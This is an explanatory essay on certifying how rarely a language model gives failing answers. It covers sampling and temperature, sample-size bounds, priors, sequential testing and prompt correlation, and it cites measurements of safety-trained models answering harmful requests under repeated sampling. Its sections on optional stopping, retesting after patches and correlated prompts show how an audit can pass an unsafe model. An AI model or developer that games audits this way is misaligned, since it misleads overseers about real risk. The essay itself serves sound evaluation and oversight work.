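# Certifying Language Models That Answer at Random: Rare Failures, Temperature and Deterministic Decoding

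## How random sampling enters a model's behaviour, and what an audit can claim

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given an input, called the prompt, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, and in ordinary use a second, much simpler program picks one of those pieces at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a different answer each time. A model that answers well in every run of a test may still give a harmful answer once in ten thousand runs, or once in ten million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical evaluation at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day.

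An audit starts from a rule, such as that a customer-service system must never refuse a refund without looking up the order. A failure is an output or action that breaks the rule, and the grader is the person or program that labels each output as a failure or not. A successful audit ends in a certificate, a written claim that the failure rate is below some threshold, which also states the confidence level and the conditions under which the claim holds. The meaning of that claim depends on where the randomness comes in.

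### From scores to a token

Language models work in tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A high temperature shrinks the gaps between scores, which makes the probabilities more even. As T falls, the gaps widen until the top token has nearly all the probability.

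Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-support agent, a model that can call software tools and act on the results. It has four candidates for its next token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (A real model would spell each action out in several tokens.)

| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
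| Escalate to a human | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Suppose that denying the request at this point is the failure. The model, the prompt and the order of the four actions stay the same, but the chance of a denial rises about a hundredfold from the left column to the right. A failure rate is therefore specific to the temperature at which it is measured.

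To make the draw, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, takes a number from a pseudo-random generator, and picks the token whose interval contains that number. At T = 1, a number below 0.637 gives the order lookup, and only a number above about 0.981 gives a denial. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the model scores the vocabulary again, repeating until the answer ends.

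The random number generator is a deterministic algorithm. It starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed yields the same sequence of draws. If the model, prompt, settings and arithmetic also match, a run with the same seed repeats token for token. Fixing the seed lets an auditor replay a failure, but it does not make the failure any rarer, because the auditor sees the same draws on every run while users get other draws.

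Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The temperature formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that accepts a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding sometimes fails to repeat its output on a shared server, because other users' requests in the same batch can slightly change the scores. Random sampling can also repeat exactly if it uses a fixed seed.

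Two further settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps three actions, because the first two add up to 0.839 and the third brings the total to 0.981. This makes a denial impossible at this step, whereas a top-p of 0.99 keeps it possible.

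Without such a cut, every word has some probability, because the exponential in the softmax is always positive. Training also encourages a model to leave a little probability on almost every word. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the training penalty for a word that occurred is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In their account, which they call idealised, a language model is a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform distribution with a small weight.

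Truncation removes tokens by probability, regardless of whether they are harmful, so it is not a reliable safety measure. When a document opens with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, and Hewitt and colleagues note that a top-p of 0.95 then removes every other continuation, including sensible ones. A harmful token stays in whenever it is probable enough, and many harmful answers consist of ordinary words.

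An auditor cannot always choose the decoding settings, which include temperature, truncation and the choice between greedy decoding and sampling. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k from their requests. For an older OpenAI model, a developer-forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api* quotes the company's guidance that temperature and top-p work only with reasoning effort set to "none". Where the provider fixes the settings, an audit through the public interface can measure the failure rate only under those settings, so the certificate must limit its claim to them.

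### From tokens to a failure probability

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.4 each give an answer a probability of about 1 in 9,500, and two hundred tokens at 0.9 each give less than one in a billion. Nearly every long answer is therefore extremely improbable on its own, including the harmless ones. An auditor learns very little from knowing that one particular bad answer is improbable, because the risk depends on the total probability of all the bad answers.

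Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, picture this as a tree. The prompt is the root, every token is a branch with its probability, and every complete answer is a leaf. The failure probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the sum of the probabilities of all leaves that the grader labels as failures:

p(x) = Σ Pr(y | x), over all failing answers y

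p(x) is the chance that one run on this prompt, with these decoding settings, ends in a failure. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query risk. For a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the tree includes the reasoning, because those tokens are sampled too. A large p(x) can depend on a single step. If the support agent picks the first token of a denial with probability 0.019 and the rest of the denial almost certainly follows, that branch alone contributes nearly 2% to p(x).

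There are too many possible answers to sum over them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of twenty tokens. Even if truncation leaves only two tokens at each step, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible answers of two hundred tokens. So although p(x) has a definite value, an auditor can only estimate or bound it.

There is good evidence that a safety-trained model's probability of failing on a harmful request is often small but seldom zero. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without any tricks to get round the models' training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1 from five safety-trained open models. With a single greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it failed at least once on 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figures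 were 0.3% and 17.9%.

The grader was another language model, which can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would show at least one spurious failure. But the same grader judged all five models, and the much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms are not the main cause of the recorded failures.

### Which prompt arrives, and which answer comes out

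Users send many different prompts. The prompt distribution is the set of inputs a claim covers, together with how often each occurs. The average failure rate P is the failure rate on each prompt, p(x), averaged over this distribution. Chance affects both which prompt arrives and which answer the model draws.

Two models can have the same average failure rate, say 1 in 10,000, but differ in how the failures are spread across prompts. In a spread-out model, every prompt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing each time it is run. In a concentrated model, one prompt in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never fail. An auditor who draws fresh prompts and runs each of them once cannot tell the two models apart, because every run has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of failing.

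If the auditor draws 1,000 prompts and runs each one 100 times, the spread-out model will produce about ten failures in the 100,000 runs. The concentrated model will most likely produce none, because there is a 90% chance that the bad prompt is not among the 1,000, and running the same prompts more times does not change that chance.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the general form, using the law of total variance: the total variance of a test score is the variance due to the questions plus the variance due to the answers. For a score that is 1 on a failure and 0 otherwise, it reads

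P(1 − P) = Varₓ[p(x)] + Eₓ[p(x)(1 − p(x))]

where Varₓ and Eₓ are the variance and the mean over prompts. In the concentrated model everything sits in the first term. In the spread-out model everything sits in the second.

If greedy decoding repeats perfectly, every p(x) is either 0 or 1. The second term vanishes, the first remains, and the average failure rate becomes the share of prompts whose one answer is a failure. Wang gives a small example of the chance variation that remains. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. A different set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5, so the gap of 2 is not evidence that either model is better. Adding prompts reduces this kind of noise, but fixing the seed or lowering the temperature does not.

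Real models lie somewhere between the two imaginary ones, and for harmful requests the prompt seems to matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times with no adversarial intent. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated failure probability rose from about 1 in 7 million for the original to about 1 in 700 for the worst rewording. Wang finds that on capability benchmarks the answers usually contribute more noise than the questions. That result is probably a poor guide to rare failures, because it concerns score differences between pairs of models on ordinary test questions.

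### Three claims that sound alike

"The model almost never does this" can mean that a particular prompt rarely fails, that the average failure rate is low, or that no failure will occur in some number N of uses, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

A low p(x) for one prompt carries no promise about the next prompt, or even about a paraphrase. A low average does not protect every prompt either: in the concentrated model the average is 1 in 10,000, and the user who sends the bad prompt gets a failure every time. The claim about N uses depends on scale. If the uses have failure probabilities p₁ to p_N and the draws are independent, Jones and colleagues give the chance of at least one failure as

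1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

With the same p throughout, the chance of no failure at all is (1 − p) to the power N. For p = 1 in 10,000:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of no failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | effectively zero |

The top row could represent an audit and the bottom row a deployment. An auditor who runs this model 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Once deployed, the model produces around 100 failures in its first million uses, even though the test was sound and neither the model nor its users have changed. The failure rate would need to be about 1 in 10 million for even a 90% chance of no failures in a million uses.

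The second row is easy to misread, because an expected count of one does not make a failure certain. Angell and colleagues make a small error here. For a million queries a day at a failure probability of one in a million, they set the chance of at least one failure equal to the expected count, which is 1, but the true chance is about 63% on any given day. The expected count is a good approximation of that chance only when it is well below one.

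The table also assumes that the uses are independent. If prompts recur, the concentrated model will go for long periods without failing, then repeat the same failure many times once the bad prompt becomes popular.

### Why a certificate bounds a rate

If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, a test of 1,000 runs would come out clean only about once in 23,000 attempts, so an auditor who sees a clean test can safely rule out that rate. The test would come out clean 37% of the time at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 90% at 1 in 10,000, about 99% at 1 in 100,000, and always at zero. A clean result is therefore consistent with any of these four rates. A longer clean test can rule out lower rates, but no finite number of clean runs separates a very small rate from zero. The test gives the auditor an upper bound, a value that the true rate lies below at a stated confidence.

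A single confirmed failure proves that the failure rate is above zero, and with more work an auditor can use it to derive a lower bound. An audit can prove that failures are absent only in special cases. For example, if decoding is greedy and the output is the same on every run, one run shows whether the model fails on that prompt, but not whether it fails on others.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0. An auditor who had tested only at 0.7 could truthfully have reported no harmful answers, but a reader would have been wrong to assume the same at 1.0. An auditor therefore has to state the decoding settings, the grader, and the prompt or the distribution the prompts came from for the bound to be meaningful.

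## How many clean samples a claim needs

The threshold in a certificate should be the number of failures the people responsible would accept in a year, divided by the number of uses in a year. If a retailer's support agent handles 10 million conversations a year and the retailer will accept ten wrongful denials in that time, the threshold is one in a million, or 10⁻⁶ per conversation.

Even a threshold that looks absurdly strict can leave an appreciable chance of failure over enough use. Civil aviation standards require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure covers only one of the many critical systems on each aircraft.

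### The bound from a clean test

The chance of n clean runs, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks as the failure rate p rises. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or about 2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it, for n above 30, to surgeons who have had no serious complications with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

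Solving for n instead gives the size of test that a threshold needs:

| Threshold | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Here, "95% confidence" means that a model whose failure rate is above the threshold would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this model's rate has a 95% probability of being below the threshold. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption about how likely low rates were before the test.

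The bound applies to the average failure rate across prompts if the auditor draws a fresh prompt for every run, or to one prompt's failure probability if every run uses that prompt. Both calculations assume independent runs and a grader that makes no mistakes.

The number of clean samples needed is about 3 divided by the threshold, and the threshold is the number of failures tolerated per year divided by the number of uses per year. As a share of a year's traffic, the test size is therefore about 3 divided by the number of tolerated failures, regardless of the deployment's size. Tolerating ten failures a year requires testing about three tenths of a year's traffic with no failures, and tolerating one requires about three years' traffic.

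### When failures turn up

A test with a few failures can still support a claim. The Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion, extends the same reasoning. After x failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound is the rate p at which x or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k from 0 to x

When x = 0, this equation reduces to the clean-test formula. A matching equation for x or more failures gives a lower bound. An auditor who wants both bounds splits the 5% chance of error evenly, with 2.5% for each. Three failures in 10,000 runs then give an interval from about 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 10,000. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided interval for a single prompt and keep the 2.5% even when the test is clean, so their upper bound is about 3.7/n. An auditor who needs only an upper bound can use the whole 5% for it and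 needs about a fifth fewer runs.

The clean test is the cheapest test for a given threshold, but it rejects a lot of good models. Take a model with a true rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times better than a threshold of 10⁻³. It has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. If the auditor decides beforehand to allow a failure or two, the test gets longer and fairer:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed for 10⁻³ | Chance that a model at 10⁻⁴ passes |
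| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 99% |

### What the runs cost

At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), a run with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 4.4 cents. A clean test therefore costs about $132 for a threshold of 10⁻³, about $132,000 for 10⁻⁶, and about $132 million for 10⁻⁹.

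Most of the cost comes from output tokens. Thinking is always on in this model and counts as output, so the 1,000 tokens have to cover both the reasoning and the answer. If these average 10,000 tokens in total, the test for 10⁻⁶ costs $1.2 million. An auditor who repeats a single prompt may qualify for the cached-input price of $0.20 per million tokens, but this would save little because input accounts for only $12,000 of the $132,000.

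Grading 3 million outputs by hand would also take 50,000 hours at one minute each, so tests of this size need an automatic grader. For short answers, almost any budget covers enough plain sampling to support a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻³, and a company's budget covers enough for 10⁻⁶. Only the largest developers could pay for 10⁻⁹. Other methods can estimate very low rates from far fewer runs, but they need further assumptions or access to the model's probabilities.

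### A proposal to regulate by certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that regulators should require statistical certificates. They observe that the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all require high-risk systems to be safe, but none sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Under their scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations over which it must hold. The developer then samples the system and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the acceptable probability.

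The separation is useful because choosing a tolerable failure rate is a political decision, and the scheme puts that decision on the public record before anyone has a test result to defend. Anyone with access to the system can then repeat the test.

The arithmetic is much weaker. Levy and Perl take 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence as their example and note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required number of samples in advance. They do not carry out the calculation. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the inequality puts the chance that the observed average falls short of the true average by t or more at no more than exp(−2nt²). For a clean test with error probability α, the resulting upper bound is

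p ≤ √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

| Threshold and confidence | Runs by Hoeffding | Runs by the exact bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³, 95% | about 1.5 million | about 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶, 95% | about 1.5 trillion | about 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹, 99% | about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | about 4.6 billion |

At a million images a second, testing the number of samples required in the bottom row would take 77 minutes with the exact bound and about 73,000 years with Hoeffding's.

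The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1. Its bound must therefore hold even for scores that vary as much as coin flips, whereas a score that is almost always zero hardly varies. The Hoeffding bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the exact bound in proportion to 1/n, so when a test finds no failures, Hoeffding requires 1/(2 × threshold) times as many samples, or 500 times as many at a threshold of 10⁻³ and 500 million times as many at 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and might make developers abandon models that are safe enough, but at the failure rates they have in mind, no developer could certify any model with such a bound.

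Using a different inequality would fix this part. Their method averages a robustness score over inputs instead of counting failures, so the binomial formula does not apply directly. But the average of a failure score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed the probability that the score is above zero, so the 3/n rule still holds when every sampled failure score is zero.

A second problem would remain, because each of those scores is itself an estimate. The tool, called RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input, records how confident the network is in its best wrong answer, fits a normal distribution to these confidences and calculates the failure probability from its tail. A one-in-a-billion tail lies six standard deviations out, where the samples provide almost no evidence about whether the curve still fits. Levy and Perl report that language models under random typing errors often fail the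 check for normality, which voids the formal guarantee. They found that the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in an exhaustive comparison. That error is small for robustness near 94%, but it is more than a million times larger than a one-in-a-billion failure probability.

Their worked example, a camera system for automatic emergency braking, is a proof of concept that was not tested on a real product. It uses the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour but does not give how many images the system processes per hour. At ten images per second, the limit would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

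### The older argument about ultra-low rates

Reliability engineers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, when software was taking over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, one copy on test would take 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years to produce one failure. To distinguish a mean of 10¹⁰ hours from a mean of 10⁹ with a small chance of error in either direction, they needed three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

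They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a month would need 16 days of testing. Much language-model work is similar. A test rig may take seconds to run a conversation that takes a customer ten minutes, and thousands of conversations can run at once. At 1,000 runs a second, 3 billion runs take 35 days. The old objection that testing takes too long therefore mostly doesn't apply here, and the obstacle is instead the price of the runs, except for agents whose tasks last hours or depend on the outside world.

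In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argue that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the outputs can be trusted. They also object to readers who credit them with a universal limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because what a test can support depends on the system and the budget.

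Their 1993 paper contains a more unsettling result, which cheap computing does not touch. Suppose an auditor has no idea what the failure rate is and treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over these values, the chance of n clean runs is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of n + m clean runs is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m runs are clean, given that the first n were:

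(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

For m = n this is just over one half, so a clean test gives only about even odds that an equally long deployment will be clean. After 3 million clean runs, the auditor should put the probability of no failures at about 50% for the next 3 million runs, 91% for the next 300,000 and 9% for the next 30 million. Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent for hours of operation. These odds are consistent with the certificate, which allows a failure rate of up to 10⁻⁶. At that rate, 3 million uses would produce three failures on average.

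The exact figure depends on what "no idea" means. The uniform prior gives 99.9% of the probability to failure rates above 10⁻³, which is a strange assumption for a carefully trained model. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near zero and raises the probability from one half to about 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues from such disagreements that an analyst with real information should include it in the calculation. It also warns that a cautious upper bound can mislead when someone uses it as a best estimate in a later decision.

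### Whether prior evidence can lower the burden

Testers can also draw on what they know before the test, such as that the developer trained the model to avoid the failure, that earlier models behaved well, and that other safeguards surround it. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle but doubt that it helps much. In their example, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. One prior belief that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance of doing so before the test starts, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

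A good track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Under the same assumption of ignorance, if all n earlier products of a method met their target, the next one meets its target with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target, even if it closely resembles the earlier ones.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) give the most careful version of this reply in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The auditor states only the probability θ that the system meets some strict engineering goal, and the method assumes the least favourable prior consistent with θ. For self-driving cars, the ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. That figure falls to 69 million if the auditor is 90%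 sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million if the auditor is only 10% sure.

When no failure occurs, the worst case puts all the remaining belief right at the threshold, and the required number of runs is approximately

n ≈ ln( 19 (1 − θ)/θ ) / (threshold − goal)

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. For the support agent, with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and a goal of 10⁻⁸, this gives 0.75 million runs at θ = 90%, 3.0 million at 50% and 5.2 million at 10%. The ordinary clean test takes 3.0 million. An auditor therefore has to be at least fifty-fifty that the model is a hundred times better than required before this method saves a single run, and a strong belief cuts the bill by a factor of four. That is worth having at 10⁻⁶. It does not bring 10⁻⁹ within ordinary reach.

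An auditor who starts with the strong belief also needs much more data if a failure occurs. In one of the self-driving cases, 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion miles after a single death, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior.

Where could a language-model auditor get a defensible 90%? Zhao and colleagues look to simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use a similar idea to explain why aircraft certification works at all. If there is a probability q that a program has no relevant fault, and a faulty program fails with probability f per use, the chance of n uses without failure is

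q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term never shrinks, however large n becomes. A bare language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gets little of this benefit, because nearly every failing answer has some small probability and q is close to zero. A short program outside the model that blocks any denial without an order lookup can benefit more, because engineers can inspect it and perhaps prove it correct.

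Flight tests cover about a thousand flights, but a successful aircraft type will make a hundred million or more. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and that each period without failures then supports confidence in a longer one. Similarly, after 3 million clean runs, a support agent could start with 300,000 conversations, provided that someone would notice a failure.

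The model can also be held to a weaker claim if other safeguards make up the difference. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that never credit safety-critical software with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, so separate safety mechanisms have to supply the rest. If the safeguard is a second model that checks the first, multiplying their failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence predicts. Two language models that share much of their training data also seem unlikely to fail independently.

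### Stopping when the result looks good

All the bounds so far assume that the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance. In practice, people watch results come in. An auditor might plan 2,995 runs for a threshold of 10⁻³, see one failure, and extend the test to 4,740 runs, where one failure is acceptable. After a second failure, the auditor extends it to 6,290, and so on.

Each of these tests is sound on its own, but using them in sequence gives a bad model several chances to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 10⁻³, the model passes the first look 5% of the time. Allowing a second look raises this to 7.6%, a third to 9.4% and a fourth to about 10.8%. An auditor who could keep adding looks indefinitely would eventually pass every such model. Discarding failed tests as "pilots" and starting again is worse. A model at the threshold has a better than even chance of at least one clean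 result in 14 separate attempts at the clean test.

Stopping early to reject a model can never produce a false pass. An auditor whose plan allows no failures can therefore stop at the first one and save the cost of the remaining samples.

The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) developed much of the current theory. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to benchmarks, where an evaluator may want to stop as soon as the estimate is accurate enough. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stopping rule to a single prompt, with sampling continuing until the upper bound falls to the permitted rate or the lower bound rises above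 it.

The simplest construction divides the permitted error among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the look after run n a share of 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 1. It combines them with Hoeffding's inequality, so it has the weakness described above. To certify a failure rate of at most 10⁻³ with 95% confidence, the method needs about 19 million runs without a failure.

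Dividing the allowed error among a few exact binomial checks at increasing sample sizes requires far fewer extra runs. Suppose the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of a false pass at the first check, 1.25% at the second and 0.625% at the third. For a threshold of 10⁻³, the model passes if it has no failures after 3,700 runs, at most one after 6,400, or at most two after 9,000. The total chance of a false pass stays below 5%, and a good model usually passes at the first check, which takes 700 more runs than the fixed test.

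### Patching a failure and reusing the test

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) starts from the common demand that developers of such software remove every known fault, so a failure in testing leads to a repair. It is a mistake to run the same test again after the repair and report the clean result.

Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 1,000, and its developer tests it on 3,000 different prompts drawn from millions. The test finds about three bad prompts. The developer trains the model to handle those three and reruns the same test, and the result is clean. Thousands of other bad prompts remain, so the true failure rate has hardly changed. The clean result was almost certain whatever the true rate was, because the developer had trained the model on the prompts it failed in the first run.

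Adding the clean runs from before the patch to those from after it is also invalid, because the patched model is a different model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount. Zhao and colleagues calculate how a milder form of this doubt affects the testing needed for a new version of a car. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an auditor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs 19 million more. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, well over twice the original test, because the auditor's strong prior belief was about the old version and only partly carries over to the new one.

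The developer also cannot extrapolate from a run of successful repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program's failure probability per input, which fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would reach their flight-control target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

A patched model needs a full-sized test on fresh samples that the developer has not seen. The old failures can be used to check separately that the repair worked, but they do not count towards the bound. A developer could still keep trying with fresh samples until a model passes by luck, so the attempts should share one error budget, as the looks did. If the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%, a clean test for a bound of 10⁻⁶ needs 3.7, 4.4 and 5.1 million runs. At 4.4 cents a run, the three attempts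 cost about $162,000, $193,000 and $223,000.

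## Choosing prompts and graders so that the samples count

The sample sizes above assume independent runs, and an auditor can break that assumption without noticing. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 prompts from customers' messages, runs each one 1,000 times and sees no failures. Counting this as a million independent runs gives an upper bound of 3 in a million. But suppose the failures are concentrated, as in the earlier example, and 1 in 2,000 of the prompts that customers send fails every time. The true average failure rate is then 5 in 10,000, and the test still comes out clean if it happens to include none of the bad prompts. The chance of that is

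(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A model about 170 times worse than the certificate allows would pass 61% of the time.

### What a repeated run is worth

A prompt that stays clean for k runs must be clean on the first, so the chance of k clean runs is at most 1 − p(x), which averages to 1 − P over the prompt distribution. A test of m independently drawn prompts therefore comes out clean with probability at most (1 − P)ᵐ, however many times the auditor runs each prompt. Without further assumptions, the upper bound on P is 3/m, or 3 in 1,000 for this test.

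That is the worst case. Repeated runs are worth more when many prompts share a small risk, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how far this is so:

ρ = Varₓ[p(x)] / (P(1 − P))

The correlation ρ between runs on the same prompt is 0 if every prompt has the same failure probability and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), k runs on one prompt are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent runs. This approaches 1/ρ as k grows, so at ρ = 0.1, a thousand runs on one prompt are equivalent to fewer than ten runs on different prompts.

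For rare failures, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a failed prompt will fail again when rerun. Two runs on the same random prompt both fail with probability Eₓ[p(x)²], and dividing by P gives the chance of the second failure given the first. An auditor who has found some failures can therefore estimate ρ by rerunning those prompts.

After a clean test there is nothing to rerun, so ρ has to come from somewhere else, and the choice matters a lot. These are the 95% bounds for the clean test of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 runs each:

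| Assumption | Upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| All runs independent | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial model | 7 in 100,000 |
| ρ = 0.1, effective sample size | 3 in 10,000 |
| None | 3 in 1,000 |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calls using the effective sample size from the formula above in such a bound a first-order heuristic. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, which assumes that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution across prompts. Kaur's template for reporting clean tests includes ρ, either estimated from the run or given as an upper bound. Because ρ cannot be estimated from a clean run, the auditor needs an upper bound, and should report 3/m if they cannot defend one.

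### More prompts or more runs per prompt

With m prompts and k runs on each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(V_between + V_within / k) / m

where V_between (prompts) and V_within (answers) are the two terms of the variance formula from Wang. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second run on every prompt cuts the variance by a third, and six runs cut it by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

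If the auditor can make N runs in total, then m = N/k and the variance becomes (k·V_between + V_within)/N. This is smallest at k = 1, or one run per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same rule for a different statistic, assuming that new prompts take no resources to obtain.

Sometimes they are not free. Survey planners face this problem when they pay to send a team to a village and must decide how many households to interview there. If a new prompt costs c₁ and a run costs c₂, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

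k = √( (1 − ρ)c₁ / (ρc₂) )

which is the formula that *Distribution and predictors associated with the use of breast cancer screening services* gives for household surveys. Suppose an expert takes $5 worth of time to write and check a prompt, a run costs 4.4 cents and ρ is 0.1. The best number is then about 32 runs per prompt. If prompts come from existing logs at a tenth of a cent each, the formula gives less than one, so every prompt should get a single run. The formula is for estimating a rate. For the assumption-free bound from a clean test, only the number of prompts matters.

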